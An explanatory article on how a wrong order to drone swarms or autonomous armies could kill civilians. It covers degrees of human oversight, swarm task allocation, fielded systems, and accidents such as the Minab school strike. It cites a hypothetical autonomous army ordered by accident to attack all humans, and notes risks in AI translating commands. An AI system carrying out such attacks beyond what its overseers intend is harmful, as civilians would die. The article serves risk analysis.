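# Drone swarms and autonomous armies: how a command error could cause mass casualties

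## What a command error in an autonomous army is

A command error in an autonomous army is an accident in which an armed force made up largely of autonomous machines carries out a wrong order and attacks people whom nobody meant to attack. The commander may have made a slip, acted on false data, or sent the order unintentionally, or software may have misread what the commander wrote.

Suppose an army has divided a war zone into numbered areas. Area 41 holds an enemy tank force, and its inhabitants left for Area 14 weeks ago, so a commander decides to let several thousand armed drones attack any moving vehicle in Area 41. When she enters the order, she types 14 by mistake. The drones fly to Area 14, where the roads are full of cars and buses, and attack them. An engineer who checked the logs afterwards would find that every sensor and program had worked correctly. The order itself would have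 been defensible if the drones had gone to Area 41.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, mentions a familiar example: an alarm clock set to "p.m." instead of "a.m." The clock rings exactly when its owner set it to ring. Scharre writes that autonomous systems do precisely what people have programmed them to do, and cannot step outside their instructions and use common sense as a person might. A human pilot over Area 14 might well have seen the buses and radioed back, though pilots do not always do so.

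### The terms

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. The US Defense Department's 2023 definition is very similar. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat that definition as the standard view, though they find that governments and scholars still have no broadly agreed definition. The weapon selects targets by using software to compare what a camera or radar picks up with a stored description of a target. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) also defines these weapons by their use of sensor processing in place of human input.

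Governments have come closer to an agreed definition. A group of government experts has met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Lundgren and Wood find that the report's definition largely follows the American one. No treaty contains the definition yet. In November the convention's members gave themselves two years to develop an instrument but did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026).

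The experts' earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), specified that a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets, though they later changed the wording. As the group neared agreement, its chair gave delegates a similar reading, recorded in another United Nations transcript, that a weapon is autonomous if people give it a class of targets and it picks the objects within that class. The commander who typed 14 was therefore using autonomous weapons, even though she chose the area and the kind of target. She had no other choices to make, and her error was in one of those two.

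The standard definition is very wide. Lundgren and Wood point out that it includes weapons that armies have had for decades, such as missile interceptors, radar-homing missiles, and even landmines. A field of a hundred thousand mines can do terrible harm, but not through a command error of the kind in Area 14, because once soldiers have laid the mines, nobody can send a new order to one of them, let alone to all of them at once.

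That capacity comes from the way machines are connected. A swarm is a group of drones (uncrewed vehicles in the air, on land or at sea) that share information and divide a task among themselves, so one order directs them all. An autonomous army is a large armed force in which machines under shared command software carry out most attacks, so one order directs far more machines than in a swarm. Command and control is the military term for the people, procedures, software and communication links through which a force gives, checks, changes and withdraws orders.

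The Defense Department calls the result of such an accident an "unintended engagement", meaning force that harms people or objects its operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Scharre quotes the department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which defines unacceptable damage by the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. Area 14 fits the definition easily, because the test is what the operators meant to hit, whatever they typed. Errors that come from false data fit a little less neatly. A commander who orders an attack on a building because a database lists it as a barracks does, in one sense, intend to hit that building, though she does not know it is a school. But she meant to hit soldiers, so the reference to commander's intent probably brings the strike within the definition, and it makes sense to class her order as a command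 error too.

### Three degrees of human control

Whether anyone can catch the mistake in Area 14 depends on what people can still do after the order has gone out. Scharre distinguishes three arrangements, which a thermostat can illustrate. If the thermostat detects a cold room but waits for its owner to press a button before it turns on the heating, the owner is "in the loop". If it runs by itself while she watches the temperature on her phone and can switch the heating off from there, she is "on the loop". If it runs by itself while she is away with no such phone link, she is "out of the loop" and finds out what it did only when she comes home.

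A person in the loop of a weapon system approves each attack. A person on the loop supervises, and the attacks continue unless she halts them. A person out of the loop cannot intervene in time. These labels describe the person's role, not how sophisticated the machine is. A mechanical thermostat in an empty house runs with its owner out of the loop, and an advanced weapon can wait for approval before every shot. The person's role affects what Scharre calls damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before someone corrects it or it stops.

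They can also make the arrangement they describe sound better than it is. Scharre's other everyday example is a self-driving car with a steering wheel and a brake for the passenger. These controls add safety at walking pace with an attentive passenger, but he calls them "merely the illusion of control" at highway speed in dense traffic, when the passenger has stopped paying attention. Similarly, he says the person in the loop needs enough information to make a decision and must not simply approve the request without considering it. Suppose an officer had to approve every attack in Area 14. If her screen showed a picture of a bus, she would have a good chance of discovering the error at the first request. If it showed only that a moving vehicle in the authorised area matched the order, she would have no reason to refuse, because that information would be correct.

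The degree of control also changes what an order contains, as Scharre's comparison of two weapons illustrates. The American HARM missile homes in on enemy radars but flies for only about four and a half minutes, so its crew has to launch it at a known or likely radar. The crew therefore judges that radar, including whether it stands near civilians. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself in striking its target, can circle for more than two and a half hours until it finds a radar by itself. Its operators judge only whether to attack radars somewhere in a wide area. If they are wrong about the place, their mistake covers everything there that matches the target description, rather than one target as with the missile, and an army of such machines multiplies the number of attacks that follow from that one judgement.

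### Errors, massacres, intruders and malfunctions

A quite different event could have left wreckage in Area 14 that looked the same, and investigators might need a long time to find out what happened.

A command error occurs when someone with authority issues an order, or the command system issues it in her name, and the machines follow it with an effect she did not want. If the commander typed 14 because she wanted the people there dead, that would be a deliberate massacre, not a command error. If she typed 41 and an enemy who had broken into the network changed it to 14, that would not be a command error either, because the enemy would have seized control and nobody with authority would have given the order the drones followed. Nor would it be a command error if the order for Area 41 reached the drones intact and a navigation fault took them to Area 14, because the machines would have departed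 from a correct order.

The massacre order and the intruder's order can nevertheless pass through the command system in the same way as the typing mistake. In each case the drones receive the number 14 with a valid authorisation, and nothing in the instruction shows who sent it or whether it was intended. If the network lets one officer redirect thousands of drones in seconds, a single typing mistake can send all of them to the wrong place. A check on the sender's identity may keep the intruder out, but it will not catch the typing mistake, because the sender really is the commander. A fixed boundary that keeps the drones away from Area 14 would work in all three cases, provided that neither the commander nor the intruder could move it. Checking the order would not have prevented the navigation fault, because the order was correct.

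Writers have tended to discuss human error and hacking together. Scharre lists them as separate reasons why an autonomous system may go wrong, along with malfunctions, software bugs and changes in the environment. He counts all of these as failures because he defines failure as the point where a system no longer behaves as its operator intends. By that definition, a command error is a failure even if every component works. Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), discusses the accidental launch of a centralised robotic army and its capture by hackers in the same passage, and compares the accidental launch to the near-misses with nuclear weapons.

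Some cases are hard to classify. An enemy might feed false reports to a commander, who then orders an attack on the wrong town in good faith. The enemy has caused the deaths on purpose, but this is still a command error because the commander gave the order based on false data. Software can also fail in different ways. If a program at headquarters turns a written instruction into the wrong target list and sends it to the whole force, the drones carry out a wrong order. If the image software aboard a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, the order was right but the drone departs from it. This difference matters a great deal for designing safeguards, but it may matter much less for the number of victims, since thousands of drones with the same image software could all make the same mistake.

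### How many deaths count as a catastrophe

"Mass casualties" has no agreed minimum number. The phrase can describe anything from a bombed market to a destroyed city. In military usage, casualties normally include the wounded as well as the dead.

Researchers who study threats to humanity have tried to define the upper end more exactly. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) define a global catastrophe as an event, or a series of directly connected events, that kills at least one million people across at least several regions of the world within minutes to several years. They acknowledge that any such threshold is debatable, and set theirs within a range from earlier work by Bostrom and Cirkovic, who thought that 10,000 deaths might not qualify but that 10 million deaths, or 10 trillion dollars of economic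 loss, would.

A million deaths is a very high threshold. Maas and colleagues put the dead of Hiroshima and Nagasaki at no fewer than 140,000 and 74,000, together about a fifth of that number. The requirement that deaths occur in several regions is just as hard for a command error to meet, because an order with one wrong area in it kills people in one place. Even a million deaths there would fall outside the definition, unless the attack set off a wider war whose victims could be counted in the same chain of events. Maas and colleagues think that swarms, if states develop them further, could in principle inflict mass-casualty attacks on cities, but they consider a global catastrophe from swarms alone unlikely in the near future. An accident like the one in Area 14 could therefore be among the worst of a war and still fall far below their threshold.

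### Where the idea comes from

People worried that many autonomous weapons might fail together before they focused on wrong orders. Scharre's 2016 report warned that a flaw in one weapon is likely to be present in every identical weapon, so large numbers could fail at once. One soldier's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. Scharre was especially concerned that weapons could turn on their own side because of hacking, enemy trickery, unexpected interactions with the environment, malfunctions or software errors. He did not list mistaken orders, but his reasoning also applies to them, because a wrong order to an autonomous army gives every machine the same mistake at once.

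Two years later, Turchin named command errors in a paper that turns common objections to the idea that drones could threaten humanity into conditions that would have to hold. To the objection that nobody is likely to build huge drone armies and use them against civilians, he replies that swarms could become a global risk only under certain conditions, including cheap mass manufacture, intense conflicts and arms races, cyberattacks, and command errors. He also imagines a chain of events, with a probability of about 1 per cent, that includes an accidental command to attack all humans indiscriminately. He says little about how such a command would come about or why nobody would withdraw it. Maas and colleagues attribute a related claim to Turchin and Denkenberger, that command errors could lead autonomous armies to cause catastrophic damage, and add that the two thought broad instability was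 more likely.

As of November 2026, no large force was known to have put most of its attacks under shared command software, but some parts of such an autonomous army existed. Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons generally did not exist, while a 2017 survey cited by Maas and colleagues found 49 deployed weapon systems able to engage targets without a human operator's involvement. Much of that gap is probably due to different definitions. Maas and colleagues also mention a 2021 UN report suggesting that a Turkish-made drone had autonomously attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya. In a joint statement that Human Rights Watch published in November 2026, an Amnesty International official cited growing reports that militaries were testing, integrating and deploying such weapons. These are individual weapons and groups of weapons inside armies of people, so anyone judging the risk of an autonomous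 army has to reason from smaller systems and from accidents with older automated ones.

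## How cheap drones are joined into swarms

Armies can afford drones by the thousand because each one costs little compared with the weapons it replaces. LUCAS, an American one-way attack drone, destroys itself when it strikes its target, as the Harpy does. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has put its price at $35,000. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $2.5 million, as much as about seventy LUCAS drones.

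The drones that cause most of the casualties in Ukraine are smaller and far cheaper. Many are "first-person view" drones, or FPVs, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. According to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, a piloted FPV for night flights costs about $700. In the same article, Andrii Chulyk, the head of Sine Engineering, a Ukrainian company that makes communication and navigation equipment for drones, estimates that an FPV able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000. At those prices, a swarm drone has to do the work of three or four piloted ones to be worth buying, leaving aside the pilots' time. Sine Engineering argues that one automated FPV can replace up to ten simpler drones on hard missions, but it also sells the automation. Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian developer, would rather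 add target-locking software to existing cheap drones.

Published output figures count different things, so they give only a rough sense of scale. In Ukraine, two million FPVs were due to enter use in 2025, according to MEXC's *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders*, a repost of David Hambling's November 2025 Forbes article. Russia builds thousands of Shahed-type drones a month, according to *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis on the Ukrainian military website Militarnyi. These are Iranian-designed, long-range one-way attack drones, which American engineers used as the basis for LUCAS. Even at two thousand a month, Russia would build 24,000 a year.

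In August 2026, *Ukraine's battlefield drone experience heads to America* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported an American admission that US military drone production trailed Ukraine's by millions of aircraft a year. The US Defense Department announced on 4 November that it had delivered more than 25,000 drones and counter-drone systems to Central Command that year. Only about 1,300 of these were one-way attack drones, which could attack the wrong town, and more than 24,000 were defences against drones, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*.

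The public figure for China is much vaguer. The Department of War memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* puts the combined output of America's adversaries, presumably including China, at millions of uncrewed systems a year. That total doesn't show how many drones China makes or whether they can work as swarms.

The accident in Area 14 requires more than large numbers of drones. If every drone has its own pilot, all the pilots have to follow a wrong order for all the drones to carry it out. Armies have two strong reasons to do without individual pilots.

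### Why armies want fewer pilots

One reason is jamming. A pilot needs a steady radio link to receive the video and steer, and an enemy can flood the link's frequencies with noise. Some crews use a fibre-optic cable instead of radio. But damage to the cable disables the vehicle, as Sam Bendett, an adviser at the American research organisation CNA, notes of ground robots in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025).

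Drones that can find their own way depend less on the link to their operator. Ukrainian soldiers already use a system of this kind to carry cargo to the front, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026). The operator marks an area on a map, and software plots a route for each drone to prevent collisions. The drones fly there without satellite navigation, which is easy to jam, and the operator takes manual control only in the last minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry calls the drones invulnerable to electronic warfare, but that seems too strong because they still rely on secure communications to keep track of their position.

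The Ukrainian company Swarmer lets its operator transmit to the drones only once a minute, as a precaution against interference, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Between transmissions, the drones coordinate among themselves. If an order were wrong, an operator who noticed the mistake just after a transmission might have to wait nearly a minute to call off the attack.

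The other reason is staff. Even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 Straits Times reprint from The Economist. This is a particular problem for Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia. Its heavy bomber drones may have to fly 35 to 60 kilometres to a target, which takes more than 25 minutes each way, and in a conventional raid each one needs its own pilot throughout. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, now assigns up to five bombers to one pilot. Software flies them to the target area, and the pilot connects to each for a few minutes to line up the strike.

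Automation does not always reduce the number of people needed. Yevhen Lesin, of a Ukrainian drone brigade, told the Ukrainian reporters who described the five bombers that launching drones automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and takes more people. When automation does shrink a crew, for example from nine to three, there are fewer witnesses who might ask why the drones are heading for a town.

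### From the order to the attack

An order to a swarm needs at least a goal, an area, a type of target and a time. "Destroy moving vehicles in Area 41 before noon" contains all four. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, an American officer in charge of autonomous warfare, gave a similar list in the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026): "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". A constraint might be a road the drones must not cross, and a priority might be attacking tanks before trucks.

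A typical Swarmer mission uses one scout drone and two bombers that each carry up to 25 small bombs. The operator sets a search zone. The scout flies over it and sends back video with possible targets marked, and the operator orders a strike on one of them. The software then works out when each bomber should attack, based on the bomber's distance from the target, remaining battery and supply of bombs. The bombers keep attacking until the software registers the target as destroyed, unless the operator aborts the mission.

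A person in that sequence sees the target before the attack, and so might notice a wrong zone. But public accounts leave some doubt about the sequence. In *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, Cherevko (2025) relays the same Wall Street Journal report and writes that the operator "commands the drones to attack once the target is located". That could mean that the operator waits to see the target before giving the command, or that he gives it in advance and the drones attack when they find something. A Ukrainian officer whose unit uses the system told the newspaper, "You set the target and they do the rest," which supports the first, safer reading.

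Drones in flight have to exchange positions, or they might collide or attack the same spot twice. They do this by sending each other short messages, and the number of messages grows much faster than the number of drones. If each of *n* drones sends a separate message to every other, one round of updates takes *n*(*n* − 1) messages, which is 6 for three drones, 600 for 25, and 9,900 for a hundred. Cherevko reports that Swarmer's drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network.

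Designers can reduce the traffic by having each drone broadcast one message to everything in range, or report only to its neighbours. But when the group spreads out, some drones are out of range of others, and the ones in between have to pass messages along, in what engineers call a mesh network. According to The Straits Times, some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of even tens of drones are still two or three years away, mainly because these networks are hard to enlarge.

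### Who divides the work

Under central control, one program tracks every machine and assigns each a task. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* relays a manufacturer's account of a program called Fury, which directs ground vehicles and aircraft together. When one aircraft finds the target vehicle, Fury redirects the others and assigns their next tasks. It also enforces limits on the whole fleet, including what the fleet is authorized to do. The account describes the operator as "in the loop for supervision", but in Scharre's terms a person who only supervises is on the loop. Central control makes it easy to compare all the options and apply one set of limits, but it works only while the machines can reach the central program.

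In leader-and-follower control, one drone carries the plan and the rest follow it. Russia's V2U attack drone uses a variation of this method, according to The Straits Times. Each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, and the colours set the order of attack. A red drone might go for the most important target and an orange one for the next. If the orange drone's camera shows that the red one has missed, the orange one attacks the red one's target instead. Since each drone watches the one ahead of it, the method apparently needs no radio link that an enemy could jam. Its obvious weakness is that a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn, and the drones behind it may follow. The newspaper does not say what a person approves after launch.

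In a swarm under distributed control, no drone leads. Every drone follows the same rules and reacts to what its neighbours do, much as starlings do in a flock. The swarm can keep operating after losing any one drone, but engineers may find it harder to predict what the whole swarm will do from those rules.

In a distributed swarm, the drones divide the work among themselves, but one operator still sets the goal. If that operator enters the wrong area, the drones will divide up that area, just as a central program would. Many systems also combine control methods. In Swarmer's missions, a person sets the zone and orders the strike, and the software on the drones handles the timing.

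### An auction among three drones

An auction is a simple way for drones to divide work without a leader. Suppose that three drones have to search three areas, called North, Centre and South, with one drone for each. Every drone's computer calculates how many minutes it would take to reach each area. The times in this example are invented:

| | North | Centre | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
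| Drone 2 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Drone 3 | 10 | 7 | 8 |

The lowest bid wins. In each round, every drone that has no task broadcasts its shortest time to any area still open.

1. Drones 1 and 2 both bid for North, with 4 and 5 minutes, and Drone 3 bids 7 minutes for Centre. The lowest bid is 4, so Drone 1 takes North.
2. North has gone, so Drone 2 bids 9 minutes for Centre. Drone 3 bids 7 again and takes it.
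3. Only South remains, and Drone 2 takes it with a bid of 12 minutes.

The drones divided the work using six bids and no central computer. They all reached the same result because they received the same bids and applied the same rule.

The auction did not find the best division. Its three flights take a total of 4 + 7 + 12 = 23 minutes. Sending Drone 1 to Centre, Drone 2 to North and Drone 3 to South would take 6 + 5 + 8 = 19 minutes, and the last area would have a drone over it after 8 minutes instead of 12. The auction gave North to Drone 1 because it was one minute closer, although Drone 1 had a good alternative and Drone 2 did not. A central program with all nine times could have compared the six possible divisions and picked the best.

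The drones can also reduce the total time by exchanging areas. If Drones 2 and 3 swap, it falls to 21 minutes. If Drones 1 and 2 then swap, it falls to 19. Each swap requires a few more messages, which may not be worth sending when the network is busy or the enemy is jamming it.

Suppose that the drones have made both trades and Drone 3 crashes on its way to South. When the others have received no messages from it for a set interval, their software puts South up for auction again. Drone 1 wins because it could fly there from Centre in 5 minutes after finishing its own search, while Drone 2 would need 9 minutes from North. Nemyx, a swarming program from the American company Auterion, does something similar with targets. Lorenz Meier, who runs Auterion, told The Economist that when the swarm loses a drone, another automatically takes over its target.

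However, Drone 3 may have gone silent because it crashed or because only its radio failed. If it is still flying, two drones will search South, which wastes some battery. If the task were an attack, two drones could strike the same place.

The bids contain only flight times. A real system might add battery life and weapons, as Swarmer's does, but none of these figures shows whether the commander chose the right place. The auction would run the same way if North, Centre and South all lay inside Area 14. Replacing lost drones also makes a wrong order harder to resist from the ground, since people who shot down Drone 3 would soon have Drone 1 overhead.

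### Swarms and salvos

Militarnyi's analysis sensibly proposes calling drones a swarm only if they share information, reassign tasks and adapt to losses. News reports often use the word for any large drone attack, but a hundred drones that fly pre-programmed routes at the same moment are a large salvo. Planners can time the routes so well that the attack looks coordinated from the ground, even though the drones never exchange a message.

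Russia's attacks with hundreds of Shahed-type drones are mostly salvos by this test. The drones generally follow assigned routes, and there is no public evidence that they redistribute targets in flight when defenders shoot some of them down. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025, was not a swarm either. It used 117 FPVs, but their coordination came from a plan that people had spent eighteen months preparing. Ukraine has gone further than Russia with real coordination, though only in small groups. The analysis concludes that neither side has combined large numbers with real coordination, and its admission about Ukraine is somewhat more credible because it comes from a Ukrainian outlet.

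Other cases are harder to judge. On 13 March 2026 Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes by 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front. The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role, but the number of drones alone is poor evidence of a swarm. In Gaza in 2021, Israel used drones to track down groups that were firing rockets. The newspaper calls them the first combat drone swarm, but how they communicated remains unclear.

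The largest swarms have flown in displays. Swarm Defense Technologies, an American company, has shown a thousand small drones flying in formation under one operator, and claims to have tested more than two thousand, according to OBOZ.UA's *В США показали концепцию воздушного щита из 1000 дронов*. The company presents the formation as a possible shield against air attack. The drones can take off, fly in any direction without hitting one another, and land, but they cannot yet intercept anything. The display is therefore little evidence of how they would perform in combat. If the company's account is accurate, though, one person can already send a command to a thousand drones.

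The difference between a swarm and a salvo matters less for command errors than for military effectiveness. If a planner copies the wrong coordinates into a hundred flight plans, a salvo will attack the wrong place as surely as a swarm would. But a salvo can attack only the places on its list, while a swarm allowed to search an area can, like the Harpy, find targets that no planner knew about.

### What armies have used and tested

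The swarms with the best evidence of combat use are small, and a person still appears to choose their targets. One example is Pasika ("apiary"), though its maker, Sine Engineering, insists that it is not an autonomous swarm. The operator assigns each drone a zone on the map and launches the drones together or one after another. They fly to their zones, avoiding one another, and circle. The operator then switches between their video feeds and picks a target for each attack. If an FPV drone has another manufacturer's guidance system, it can steer itself to the target after the operator locks on.

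The Straits Times includes Pasika among swarming systems, while Sine's founders told Hambling that it is a "human-centered coordination layer". The founders' description seems more accurate, because the drones coordinate their flights but a person divides up the targets. The founders also claim that Pasika makes operators three to five times as efficient as conventional FPV crews, but nobody independent appears to have measured this. A soldier in Ukraine's National Guard told The Economist that the system had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which might have moved too quickly for individual drones to stop.

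Pasika has another use that is closer to the accident in Area 14. Bomber drones can fly automatically to targets that soldiers located earlier, such as buildings or firing positions, and drop their bombs. A person still chooses each target, but perhaps hours before the attack. If civilians have since moved into a targeted building, the drone will kill them even if it flies exactly as instructed.

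Swarmer's software leaves less of the attack to the operator. Serhii Kupriienko, the company's founder, told Defense One in September 2025 that Ukrainians had carried out more than 70,000 operations with it, though these were not necessarily swarm attacks. In Cherevko's account, one officer said his unit had used the system over 100 times, typically with three drones, and other units had launched up to eight at once. The company had tested it with 25 drones and was preparing to test it with 100. *Drone Swarms Go to War* adds that the software's designers intended it to handle up to 690. The gap between that figure and the three drones typically used shows how far manufacturers' claims can exceed what soldiers do.

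The reduction in staff is also modest. Swarmer's system cuts a crew from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and an operator. A typical group has three drones, so that still leaves one person for each drone. If the same three people could direct 100 drones, there would be about 33 for each person, and a mistake by any one of them could affect many more drones.

In January 2026 the Department of War released a video from its Swarm Forge programme demonstrating Auterion's Nemyx software, in which several FPV drones hit targets in quick succession. According to The Straits Times, the operator selected a target and the software handled the rest of the attack. The newspaper also suggested that the system may already be in use in Ukraine. Auterion has supplied tens of thousands of kits that add artificial intelligence to Ukrainian drones, and Nemyx runs on the same computer as those kits.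 An army might therefore be able to turn many drones it already owns into swarms by adding software.

Russia's state arms company, Rostec, claims that one operator could control up to ten attack drones with a system it has developed. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, describes field tests in which groups of drones patrolled an area, and when one found a target, it sent the coordinates to the rest. Several drones could then strike together once the operator had confirmed the target. Nobody has independently verified the company's claims. If they are accurate, a person must still confirm the target, but a single confirmation can release several weapons.

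Britain's trial is easier to interpret because its aims were narrower. The British Army spent eight weeks in 2026 experimenting with eight drones under collective control, according to Dstl, the defence ministry's laboratory. Dstl tested two industry systems, one from BlueBear and the other from a group of companies led by Applied Intuition, and gave surveillance and reconnaissance as examples of intended tasks. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reports a similar trial on Salisbury Plain that June, in which British, American and Australian troops launched up to six drones at once to scan areas of ground. A wrong order in such a trial would make the drones film the wrong area. The Army plans further trials in 2026 and 2027, and the results should help it decide what to buy.

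The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is software that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet of drones from different makers, in the air, at sea and on land. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, opened a contest for it on 13 January 2026 with up to $100 million in awards. Companies compete in increasingly difficult rounds and drop out if they fail one. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, evaluators test each entry live and consider whether it reduces the operator's workload and can bring together different kinds of machine.

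On 19 November 2026 the department announced progress on the software, which it described as a way to use cheap, expendable drones in large numbers, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, a manager of the department's drone programmes, said that the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". The announcement gave no figure for how many vehicles one person had directed, and the department will publish results only when the contest ends. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* gave the contest's length as six months, so it has apparently overrun.

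Being at the centre could mean that a human approves each action, or only that a human supervises and can intervene. According to the January announcement, the human would remain the "ethical decision maker" and would always understand what the system was doing and why. That would be hard to guarantee when one person directs a whole fleet, and nothing public yet shows how the software would make it possible.

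The Decoder also reports that later phases of the contest include finding targets and then attacking them. The commander would speak or write the order, and software would convert it into instructions for the drones. Several defence officials told Bloomberg that they were uneasy about putting generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, into weapons. They said it should only translate commands and never control the drones' behaviour. OpenAI, which takes part through Applied Intuition, has limited its contribution to functions such as voice control. Even an AI model that only translates commands could put the wrong area into an order before any drone received it.

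## How a wrong order arises

An order passes through several stages between a commander's intention and a drone's instructions. The commander forms a picture of the battlefield from reports and databases, decides what to attack, and speaks, writes or types the order. Software turns the order into coordinates, target descriptions and times, and the drones follow these instructions until the order expires or someone cancels it. The commander who typed 14 made her mistake while entering the order, but a mistake at another stage could have killed the same people.

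Investigators have examined several accidents that began at different stages. In 2018 an official in Hawaii warned the whole state of a missile attack that was not happening. In 2020 an Iranian missile crew shot down an airliner, in 2022 an Indian missile flew into Pakistan, and in 2026 American missiles destroyed a school in Iran. These accidents are relevant because an autonomous army would also depend on target databases, radars, exercises and launch procedures, although none of them involved an autonomous swarm and the one in Hawaii involved no weapon.

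### False or outdated data

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The missiles apparently hit the site planners had chosen. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American target data still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

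The US military began a full investigation in March but has not released the results. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold them until after the elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. Most of what the public knows about the investigation therefore comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Other outlets' reports, such as The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, rely on the same reporting, so they do not confirm it independently.

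According to those officials, there had been evidence for years that the site had changed. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst recorded changes as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database that supplies targets. The entry in the main database stayed the same, and planners later fed it into the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 sources of data for commanders. The school came out as a recommended target for the first day.

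The Free Press Journal, citing The New York Times, reports that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But the commercial image from 2018 is even older and does show it. The officials' images may have been older than reported, or less detailed.

The planners were also in a hurry. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the staff's work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. The officials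 did not know whether a review would have caught the mistake.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a somewhat different account that three sources gave CNN. They said the Pentagon's targeting platform did contain alerts telling staff to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored the alerts for "expediency". In Bloomberg's account, at least some people were waiting for a warning that the software's maker says it never promised to give. Both accounts could be true of different people or programs, and they suggest different remedies. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target. It would not help much if staff were ignoring alerts, but a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies.

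If these accounts are right, Minab was the kind of command error in which a commander attacks a school because a database lists it as a barracks, but that doesn't excuse it. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission also said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

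Minab shows that a false entry can survive for years, even after someone has noticed it, and pass through a process that normally includes analysts, lawyers and operational commanders. Drones working from the same entry would have attacked the same building. The number of such mistakes also grows with the length of the target list. If one entry in 200 were dangerously out of date (a rate invented for this example), a list of 1,000 targets would contain about five such entries and a list of 10,000 about fifty. Software can lengthen the list in minutes, but someone still has to check whether a building has become a school.

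A sensor can also produce false data. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 soon after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's investigators reported that the unit's missile system was misaligned by 105 degrees. World of Aviation, citing the Iranian report, wrote that the airliner was on a heading of 309 degrees, roughly north-west, but the system gave its heading as 56 degrees. The aircraft therefore seemed to be approaching from the south-west, the direction of Iraq, when it was flying away from Tehran's airport.

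The crew tried to report the target to a coordination centre, which never received the message. According to the Iranian report, as quoted by OPSGROUP, the operator fired without receiving a reply, although the rules did not allow him to fire if he could not reach the centre. Janes (2020) points out that the centre had cleared the same flight for take-off four minutes earlier, so it might have recognised the mistake if the message had arrived.

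An official Canadian team put more of the blame on the operator's superiors. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* accepts that he probably failed to align the system properly, or to notice the fault in the six hours after the unit deployed. But it argues that a 105-degree error should have been obvious to the unit's commanders, who had very likely dealt with the unit over earlier departures that morning. It also criticises Iran for examining only the operator's decisions. This seems fair, because the earlier flights should have appeared in the wrong place too.

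By Iran's account, nobody with authority ordered the launch and the operator broke a standing order to hold fire, so it was not strictly a command error. But it shows why false sensor data can be so convincing. A constant misalignment turns every direction by the same angle, so the objects on the screen keep their correct positions relative to one another. To find the fault, someone has to compare the screen with an outside source, such as a list of departures. If a misaligned radar supplied an army's shared map, a commander could choose a target carefully and still send every drone to the wrong place.

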